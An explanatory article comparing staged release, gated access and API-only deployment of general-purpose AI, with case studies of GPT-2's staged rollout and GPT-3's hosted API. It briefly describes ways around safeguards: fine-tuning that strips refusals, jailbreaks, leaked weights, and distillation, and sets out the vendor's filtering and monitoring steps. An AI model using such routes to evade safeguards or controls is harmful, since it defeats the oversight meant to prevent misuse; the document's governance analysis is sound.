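# Staged release, gated access and API-only deployment of general-purpose AI: safety measures or platform control?

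## What these release methods are and how to judge them

Staged release, gated access and API-only deployment are three ways AI developers limit the use of a new model. Developers apply them mainly to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI drew wide attention to such limits in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, and developers still use all three methods in 2026. They usually cite safety as the reason. A model that writes good software can also write malicious software, and a company that controls access can keep out some of the people who would misuse it. Critics usually object that this control also gives the company power over its customers and rivals, whether or not it improves safety.

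### Weights, hosting and APIs

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", though Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

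The alternative is to keep the weights private and offer a hosted model, which runs on computers that the vendor (the company that develops the model and controls access to it) owns or rents. Ordinary users reach a hosted model through a website or an app, while other companies' software reaches it through an API, an interface for sending requests and getting answers, as with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Every request passes through the vendor's systems, so the vendor can log it, filter it, cap the number a customer sends, or close the account. The vendor can also change or retire the model without asking anyone. Filters and account monitoring, together with the refusals that developers train into the model, are called safeguards.

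A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but once people have downloaded them, it permanently loses most of these powers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. Two concern lost control, because the developer cannot take back copies already in circulation and by default cannot see how people use them. The other three are broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model on one's own hardware, which matters a good deal to a hospital or a bank with confidential data.

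### When, who and in what form

Staged release restricts when people get a model. The developer releases it in steps, by size, capability or group of users. Gated access restricts who gets the model to people or organisations that the vendor or a government has approved. API-only deployment restricts how people get access. Anybody may be able to use the model, but only as a service, and the vendor keeps the weights.

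A single release can use all three methods. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered an API, and finally published the full weights. Distinguishing the methods is still useful because an argument about one often fails for another. For example, the objection that an attacker can simply wait is serious for a staged release but doesn't apply to a permanent gate.

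Much later writing on the subject starts from the six-level scale that Solaiman proposed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The first level is the fully closed system, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which nobody outside the company could use. The next four are gradual or staged release (GPT-2), hosted access through a simple interface (the image generator Midjourney, or ChatGPT), access through an API (GPT-3), and downloadable weights (Meta's OPT-175B). The last is the fully open system, whose developer publishes everything including the training data, as the BigScience research community did with BLOOM. More open release makes outside research and audits easier and misuse harder to control.

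Solaiman treats gating as a separate option that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access. On this account, gates on downloads are unreliable because researchers share credentials and can pass the weights to colleagues, though these gates still make access somewhat harder.

Staged release fits the scale rather badly because it describes movement along the scale, while the other five levels describe positions on it. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, placed at "staged" because of its original release, may now count as downloadable. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) criticise spectrums more broadly for implying that the uses of a model grow evenly with openness, when much may depend on which component a person gets and what they can do with it. They prefer to describe access by the aspect of the model on offer (weights,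 training data, outputs), the style of access (querying, inspecting, fine-tuning) and the group that receives it.

Solaiman later moved beyond the scale too. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a release decision determines only whether a component is available. Whether anyone can use it also depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, APIs and required skill) and utility (which languages the model handles, whether it accepts images and how much text it accepts). These conditions affect how widely the component can be used. Wider use means more people who benefit, more malicious users and more work for whoever has to police the system.

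To show what this adds, they compared two open-weight and two closed models that were among the strongest in early 2025. In the prices below, a token is a word or part of a word.

| | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | DeepSeek v3 (DeepSeek) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Hardware for running it oneself | 8 to 12 Nvidia H100 chips, from about $200,000 | 8 Nvidia H200 chips, about $256,000 | Not possible | Not possible |
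| API price per million tokens, input | $5 | $0.07 to $0.27 | $10 | $3 |
| API price per million tokens, output | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image input | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The models and prices are long out of date, but the pattern is still useful. For most individuals, an open-weight model that needs $200,000 worth of chips is less accessible than a closed one with a free chat page. The difference shrinks when other companies host the open model and sell access to it, as they did with Llama and DeepSeek. It nearly disappears for small models, such as a reduced version of DeepSeek's reasoning model that could run on a personal computer. Users could fine-tune all four models in some form, and Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override a closed model's safeguards too, so the fact that a model is closed is weaker evidence that it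 is well guarded than it seems.

### What experts expected of staged release

Hard evidence on whether these methods work is scarce. Kembery and colleagues complain that research on access relies largely on theoretical risks and benefits. Expert opinion, however, has been collected systematically. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination to take a survey. The 76 who completed it rated 27 measures on a five-point scale for how well each would reduce four kinds of risk, picked the ten they thought would work best together, and could explain their answers in writing.

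One of the 27 was "deploying powerful models in stages", which the survey defined as starting with few applications and users and widening API access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. A developer would also have to go through such a stage before publishing any weights.

Those in favour thought that a limited release would reveal problems early, while few people had access, and would give the developer time to adapt its safeguards. Several pointed out that other industries already work this way. The objections were more varied:

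- Some risks appear only at large scale or with a diverse public, so a small first stage may miss them.
- Malicious users can wait for the full release before they attempt anything serious.
- Early access for some creates inequality. Only one expert raised this.
- A quiet first stage can create false assurance if it missed a major risk.

The point about waiting seems to me the most important of these, and it is only partly right.

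Delaying attackers' access to a capability sets them back if other people use the delay to fix what they would have attacked. A period when defenders can use a capability and attackers cannot is a defensive window, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 relied on one. The objection still holds if nobody uses the delay to make those fixes.

The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities include filtering of inputs and outputs, which drew 51 to 84 per cent agreement from experts depending on the risk, but not staged deployment. A developer can enforce such filters only on a model that it hosts, so the experts favoured a measure that API-only deployment makes possible over slow release itself. They were less supportive of identity checks on customers, which are common in gated access. Several thought that checks would hinder unsophisticated offenders,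 but many doubted their overall effect, and 9 per cent called them infeasible, the highest figure for any measure.

These survey answers are opinions about effectiveness, and only 8 per cent of respondents came from industry. Uuk and colleagues also asked them to imagine that the law obliged developers to adopt each measure, that developers carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. A vendor that stages a release voluntarily need not meet any of those conditions, so the answers probably overstate how well staged release works in practice.

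### Two claims that can both be true

Supporters of these methods claim that they reduce misuse, while critics claim that they entrench vendors. Evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other, because the same controls have both effects. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of blocking a model in certain regions, which can prevent misuse from those regions but also deprives people there of the model's benefits. Similarly, a vendor can use an account system to expel competitors as well as fraudsters.

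This tension dates back to at least 2019. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a paper from that year by Whittlestone and Ovadya, who argued that the content, timing and distribution of a release each affect the balance between malicious use and concentration of power. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that some leading firms present stricter licensing as responsible gatekeeping. A firm would say this whether its main concern was safety or sales, so the statement does little to show which it is.

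A vendor that hosts a model always has platform control, which is the power to decide who may use the model, for what and on what terms. Kapoor and colleagues stress that closed developers decide unilaterally what model behaviour is acceptable, and compare these developers to social media platforms.

Entrenchment is platform control that makes it harder for rivals to compete or for customers to leave. A claim of entrenchment needs separate evidence, such as contract terms that forbid customers from building competing products, or customers who lost access and had no comparable alternative. Open release does not necessarily prevent entrenchment. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to help competition among companies that build on models. But they put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million, and they doubt that openness will do much to reduce concentration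 among suppliers of chips and computing.

The supporters' claim should be judged by marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step test around this idea. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists anyway, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the release adds to the risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

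In their own two worked examples, they judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low and the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and does not carry over to the far stronger models of 2026. The method is still useful for comparing open weights with an API release of the same model, because the analyst must account for the ways around the API's safeguards before calling it safer.

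Judging releases by marginal risk has two known weaknesses. Tse and colleagues warn that increases in risk that look acceptable one release at a time can add up to a large increase, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their test is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it leaves out the benefits of openness and the downsides of withholding a model.

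### Five questions for every case

1. Was the capability available elsewhere? If attackers could get the same help from another model, a restriction prevented little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year, so the answer can change quickly. For a particular skill the gap may be much smaller. On a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in August 2025.

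2. Did the restriction hold? Weights leak, users share accounts, and jailbreaks get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, which leaked after 12 days. Hosted models have their own weak point: according to the second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

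3. What did anyone do with the time or information gained? A delay reduces harm only if somebody repairs software, studies misuse or improves safeguards in the meantime. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks at least and sometimes years, which is a useful check on very short stages.

4. Who decided, and who gained commercially? *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the main proposals for graded access leave the decision to the developer, and suggests that regulators run the tiers instead. European rules go part of the way. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must reduce risks that they find unacceptable, and staged access is one permitted means, but the companies still make the assessment. A commercial gain does not refute a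 safety reason, though it is grounds for asking for better evidence.

5. Would a less restrictive measure have done as well? A shorter delay, a filter on one dangerous subject or a controlled download for approved users might have prevented the same harm at less cost to everyone else. Tse and colleagues recommend asking which release channel suits a model before asking whether to release it at all. Nobody can observe the release that did not happen, so the best available evidence is usually a comparable model that another developer released on looser terms.

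## GPT-2 in 2019: release in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and said it was not sure this was the right decision.

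*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, gives a detailed account of how OpenAI reached its decision, based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Fear of misuse was one motive, and some people urged OpenAI not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. The decision was also partly symbolic. A senior staff member told Shevlane that publication habits had to start changing while the idea still seemed like a joke, or researchers would not be ready when it mattered. OpenAI also wanted to speak first, as its staff expected other laboratories to release such models in the ordinary way. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model.

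### The schedule and the reasoning behind it

The first release was only partial, and OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began to use the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger model, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revised stance. The sizes below are given in parameters, also called weights. The first model released had 8 per cent as many parameters as the full model.

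| Date in 2019 | Largest version public | Published with it | What OpenAI was still waiting to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text | How the AI community would respond |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector | Results on bias, detection and misuse; whether others would copy the model |
| 20 August | 774 million | Model contract for sharing with partners, first version of a long report | Partners' findings; any malicious use of this version |
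| 5 November | 1.5 billion (full) | A stronger detector, updated report | Nothing that affected the schedule |

The plan depended on size. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so each smaller version could serve as a trial for the next. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Publish a version too weak to do much damage, and watch what people do with it.
2. Lend the larger versions to a few outside groups, who study misuse and detection before the public can download them.
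3. Give everyone else time, so that researchers can build defences and the public can learn to distrust what it reads.
4. Decide before each release whether to go on.

At each stage, OpenAI could hold back only the next version. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plans for the full model, but it didn't say how much misuse that would take. Trials of smaller versions could also miss a danger that appeared only at full size, though partners with early access to the full model partly covered this gap.

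OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the staged release, summarises the partners' contract. A partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. This gave it a veto over studies that supplied much of the evidence for its own release decision.

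### Did readers believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They then asked people recruited online to judge the text each model wrote to continue it.

In the researchers' first experiment, about 66 per cent of readers found the stories from the 355-million version credible. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for the real article. But a person had picked the best stories from each batch. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the published version of the research, explains that the researchers threw out texts with obvious errors, including one that went from North Korea to a recipe for Easter cake. They also surveyed each model size on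 a different date, with prompts of varying length. The experiment is decent evidence that a patient propagandist could get usable articles out of GPT-2, but poor evidence of how much more dangerous the full model was than the smaller ones, because picking the best outputs hides differences in the rest.

A second experiment dealt with that problem. OpenAI generated 300 stories per model, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements, without any human selection. Two hundred respondents per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

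| Version | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The rise in average ratings from the 355-million to the 774-million-parameter model was statistically significant, but the rise from there to the full model was not. OpenAI gave the small size of the second rise as a reason to release the full model. That is a fair reading of the averages, but a non-significant difference in samples of 200 does not show that two models are equally dangerous. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, and 19 readers gave the full model's stories top marks on all three ratings, against 14 for the 774-million version.

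Both experiments used a single news story, and the second again tested the model sizes one after another. Neither measured whether anyone changed their mind, or how much cheaper a disinformation campaign would become. Both also tested the model without fine-tuning, whereas the Middlebury group found that fine-tuning on a narrower set of texts made the output seem more human. The scores are therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what a determined user could do.

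### Could anyone detect it?

OpenAI tested detectors on an equal mix of human and machine text, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A simple classifier was 88 per cent accurate on text from the smallest version and 74 per cent accurate on text from the full model. When the model chose only from the 40 most likely next words, which makes its prose more predictable, accuracy rose to 97 and 93 per cent respectively. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built on another language model and released in November, reached about 95 per cent on the full model.

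A detector that is 95 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 are machine-written and the detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time in either direction. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 posts written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts are false positives. This is why OpenAI had written in August that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

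The tests also made the detectors look better than they were. They mostly used long passages, and accuracy fell below 90 per cent for texts shorter than about 70 words, as many social media posts are. In one test, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, as a writer of fake reviews might, and left the detector unchanged. Its accuracy dropped to 76 per cent. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that an existing detector then missed most of the output. In the group's small sample, however, the detector almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred could justify suspicion of a whole network of accounts.

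These results informed OpenAI's decisions, but none of them stopped the release schedule, and it is hard to identify a decision that they determined. In August, OpenAI wrote that the credibility findings had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but the same post announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version. In November, it released the full model although its best detector was still far less accurate than it had said was necessary. It did so partly to help people improve detection. OpenAI also said it had kept to the plan after others published larger models because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

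### The copies

OpenAI had admitted in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. How these groups reproduced the model is probably the most instructive part of the case, and most of the detail comes from Shevlane.

The first serious one was Grover, which a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built in about two months and announced in late May. Grover specialised in fake news, and readers trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by people. The team withheld the largest version from the public, but researchers could ask for it by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, googled their names before the team gave them the model.

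In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work took him about 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided for free. An OpenAI manager explained the risks to him but did not convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself probably mattered little but that a habit of caution would matter later, and Leahy dropped the plan. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.

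On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published one. On standard tests of text prediction, their model was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. They had used $500,000 worth of free Google computing and said they had wasted most of it. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer towards a chosen style or subject.

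Google's generosity was partly commercial. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its chips, and that for a while GPT-2 was good advertising for the chips. Nvidia, which sells competing chips, released code for training an even larger model but did not release the weights. Both companies were much larger than OpenAI and had reasons to make such models easier to build while OpenAI was trying to slow their spread.

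Some companies respected OpenAI's restriction. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, said it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same although it thought the fears were exaggerated. Shevlane estimates that without the staged release, a malicious actor could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2 four to seven months earlier, and calls the staged release a partial success, which seems right. The delay was long compared with those in OpenAI's and Google's staged releases of 2026. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, a close equivalent had been public for almost eleven weeks, so the last stage of the restriction provided very little protection.

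Withholding might still work for other models, because GPT-2 was unusually easy to copy. Its methods were public, its training text came from the open web and the computing cost was modest. Far fewer groups could copy a model that cost a hundred times more to train. OpenAI also gave so few laboratories access that they had less reason to cooperate.

### Publicity and closed science

Many researchers disliked the staged release. The interviews and public posts in Shevlane's thesis contain two main complaints, which need different answers.

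One criticism was that OpenAI was exaggerating its own work. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of known methods, and one researcher joked that it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points and was therefore dangerous. OpenAI had also briefed journalists before other scientists, at a time when it was moving away from non-profit status and raising money. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn about a new capability without claiming credit for it, so the accusation would probably have come whatever OpenAI's motives were. Still, OpenAI's staff did want attention. They told Shevlane that they hoped to set the terms of the debate and change how the field publishes, so publicity was part of the method. It is unclear from the interviews whether it also helped with investors.

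The idea that OpenAI was protecting a product has much less support. OpenAI did exercise power over researchers, but it sold no access to GPT-2 during the nine months and then gave the weights away.

The other, stronger complaint was that researchers outside the four partners had to wait for each public release like everybody else. Zellers told Shevlane that withholding the model was the biggest danger, because adversaries would eventually build their own and nobody would have studied the defences. A postdoctoral researcher argued that one laboratory alone cannot find all the good and bad uses of a model. But a researcher at a large academic laboratory called the argument for release motivated reasoning, and said that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced good defences against nuclear weapons. A member of OpenAI's policy team said that AI researchers could help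 with detection but had no idea how such a model might be used to topple a government in East Africa.

Both sides have a point about what research can achieve, but the practical case for wider access is hard to dismiss. When the Grover team asked for GPT-2, OpenAI offered them a demonstration page with a smaller version, which was useless for their planned study. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it, and both groups then built their own. A broader programme for vetted researchers would have carried some risk of leaks, and Zellers's own checks show how casual vetting can be. But it might have lengthened the delay by removing a reason to copy the model.

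### "No strong evidence of misuse"

With the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This has at least three possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have kept it from people who would have misused it, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing.

The value of the finding depends on how OpenAI looked for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues describe monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and talking to security experts and officials. They found some discussion of misuse, mainly about spam and phishing, and a small number of explicit plans. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by May. The monitors found no sign of anyone writing code to carry out the plans.

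This is real evidence about amateurs and small-time spammers, who often discuss and share tools in the open. It is almost no evidence about governments or organised criminals. Solaiman and colleagues concede that these groups are hard to observe, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI could not make up for this by searching the internet for GPT-2's prose, because its detectors did worst on short text and text from fine-tuned models, which is what a spammer or propagandist would be likely to produce.

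The explanation that the delay prevented misuse is harder to assess. For the first six months only a few research groups had the larger versions, so the absence of misuse in that period is little evidence about them. From late August anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version or the Brown copy, and OpenAI still had found no misuse by November. This is only weak evidence against the idea that many capable abusers were waiting for a bigger model, because eleven weeks is a short time to build a working spam operation.

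The delay was also poorly suited to stopping the people most worth stopping. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly actors with low or middling skills and resources. The least skilled of these appeared unable to do much with the model, while a state that wanted one could train its own. The delay therefore mattered most for people who could build a spam tool but were unable or unwilling to reproduce GPT-2, and nobody knows how many there were.

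OpenAI could have learned more by testing its own search for misuse. A partner could have run a small mock campaign with GPT-2 text to see whether the monitors noticed. A second search some months after the full release would have given a comparison with the period of restriction. Neither step would have solved the basic problem that people were running the model on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see them. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020, it provided access through an API and kept the model itself.

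## GPT-3 in 2020: access only through an API

GPT-3 was a larger version of GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. It could attempt a task that nobody had specifically trained it to do, such as translating a word into French, if the request included a few examples. Shevlane points out that this made hosting more practical, because customers could adapt the model to their own purposes without having a copy of it. OpenAI published the research paper in May 2020 and opened the API in June.

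### The file and the tool

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the safety argument for this arrangement. A trained model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On the right computer, it is also a tool that can finish an essay or sort social media posts by political topic. Publishing the weights gives away both, but a developer who hosts the model can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Some biology laboratories already do something similar when they print DNA to order, screening the orders and keeping the printing equipment to themselves.

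The alternative is to publish some of the information and hold back the dangerous part. This can work for facts, as when a sniffer dog reveals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it, but it works badly for models, because the same weights produce both useful and harmful text. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the code needed to generate text from it, so users couldn't generate anything unless they found replacement code online, which let them generate the offensive text along with the rest. Shevlane puts GPT-2's staged release in the same category, since the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks too.

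Structured access, as he defines it, needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Developers can build these into the model or apply them through procedures. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing these limits by retraining the model or building their own version, for instance through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs.

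### One request through a hosted system

OpenAI's documentation suggested that a company would probably be allowed to build a tutor on GPT-3 that answered only mathematics questions.

1. **Account.** The tutor's software sends the question to the vendor under the company's account. The vendor can refuse the request if it has closed the account or doesn't serve that country, and can limit how many requests the account makes.
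2. **Input filter.** The software has placed the question inside a fixed template, which includes a sample question about politics and a polite refusal to answer it. The vendor can check that the template is still there, and can block input that breaks its rules.
3. **Model.** The model runs on computers that the vendor controls. The vendor can replace it with an updated version for every customer at once.
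4. **Output check.** A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, can look for banned content in the answer. The vendor can also restrict the technical detail that it returns. GPT-3's API showed the probabilities of only the five likeliest next tokens by default, presumably to make distillation harder.
5. **Log.** The vendor can keep a record and search it for patterns that no single request would reveal. If something looks wrong, its staff can test the product themselves, ask the company to change it, or cut off access.

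A hosted model does not necessarily have all these checks. In one version of its API policy, OpenAI warned users that they were dealing with the "raw model", which did not filter out biased or negative responses. Developers could add a free content filter. Early protection therefore depended heavily on reviewing products before launch and monitoring them afterwards.

If OpenAI had released the weights, it would have lost all of these controls except the behaviour trained into the model, and users could then have trained that out. Shevlane describes some ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone alters them, but he calls this approach an uphill struggle.

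Hosting also changes how a developer can learn from mistakes. OpenAI could not undo any step in GPT-2's staged release, but with GPT-3 it could offer the largest version immediately to a small group, see what went wrong and tighten the rules.

### Why OpenAI chose an API

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were expensive to run and took expertise to operate, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses. The third was that OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse, because it could adjust access if a use turned out to be harmful.

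The point about cost was a good one. Connor Leahy, who by then was helping to build open copies of GPT-3, told Shevlane that running the full model would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. People complained that even his group's 2.7-billion-parameter version was unusable.

Shevlane's interviews suggest that OpenAI had a commercial motive for the API, but not at first. The API began around January 2020 as an internal tool that let more OpenAI staff experiment with the model. The idea of turning it into a product came soon afterwards. One employee mentioned the incentive to make money and the value of showing Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, that OpenAI could do so. After the API appeared, TechTalks pointed out that when OpenAI announced the investment, it had written that building a product would mean changing its focus and that it would license its technology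 instead.

Shevlane suspects that OpenAI would have kept GPT-3 closed for a long time even without a product to sell. Some of its researchers worried about speeding up the race towards more general AI. They delayed the paper and deliberately made it dull. The API undid much of that effort, because early customers posted impressive demonstrations and GPT-3 became one of the most hyped AI systems up to that time. The API let OpenAI control how its own model was used, but it also drew attention to the method, which other laboratories could copy. Several Chinese groups soon built similar models.

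### The rules and the review

At first, only approved customers could use the API. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest, including social media posts, case by case. The more freely a product let its users generate text, the less likely OpenAI was to approve it, because an unrestricted product would have given its users access to the whole model without OpenAI's rules.

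Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product. The review covered whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. According to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, OpenAI also used the review form to request a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and the developer's growth plans. A reply to a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?* described the main purpose as ensuring that products were safe. Growth plans are relevant to safety because a larger product can do more damage, but they are also useful to a supplier that might one day compete with its customers.

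OpenAI relaxed these controls in steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Private beta for approved customers, with review of every product before launch |
| November 2021 | No waiting list in supported countries; review before launch continues |
| October 2022 | Developers submit products for review but need not wait for approval |
| November 2022 | Developers no longer register products; OpenAI relies on automated and manual monitoring |

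When it ended the waiting list, OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more reliably. It also published a list of banned content, including hate, harassment, political campaigning, deception and malware. It banned adult content because its systems could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable examples. The change log of OpenAI's *Usage policies* records the two changes of late 2022. Better monitoring and the difficulty of reviewing products by hand for a growing number of customers are both plausible reasons for the loosening, but OpenAI published too little about its monitoring for outsiders to judge how much each mattered.

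### The licence to Microsoft

Microsoft (2020) announced in September that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for use in its own products, and described this as part of democratising AI. The API would continue to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In its shorter notice, OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" and told API customers that nothing would change for them.

In Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model*, a Microsoft spokesperson explained that "exclusive" meant the company would get "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Other customers could send requests to GPT-3, but Microsoft could build the model directly into its software. Gizmodo asked what else the exclusivity covered and received no immediate answer. It concluded that Microsoft was shutting out competitors, specifically Amazon.

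Neither company gave a safety reason for the exclusivity. Limiting the number of copies arguably reduced the risk of a leak, and Microsoft was already hosting the model. But that would justify licensing the model to a few companies chosen for their security, rather than only to OpenAI's main investor.

### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it saw

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared the company's early fears with nearly two years of experience. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring mainly around dangers that it and outside researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that wrote software. It had since stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spamming people about dubious medical products and acting out racist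 fantasies. These two uses had been less prominent in its risk assessments.

OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger. The study shows what a vendor can learn by hosting a model. OpenAI could hardly have run it with GPT-2, when it searched public forums for signs of misuse.

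OpenAI's monitoring also detected that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. This emerged in April 2021, and OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had anticipated problems with political content but was somewhat surprised by this case.

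OpenAI could not detect every breach of its rules. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help posts and passed them off as human work. He had no account, so a doctoral student ran his requests for him. Porr published about one post a day for two weeks, and one reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. He stopped by choice, not because OpenAI noticed. The posts contained nothing objectionable and broke the rules only because he presented them as human work, which OpenAI could not see from the text.

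Influence operations are also hard to detect. A propagandist's product review or news comment can look exactly like anyone else's, whereas a classifier can recognise a racist fantasy comparatively easily. The difference between expected and observed misuse is therefore reasonable evidence that OpenAI's early list of dangers was too short, but only weak evidence that covert propaganda was rare.

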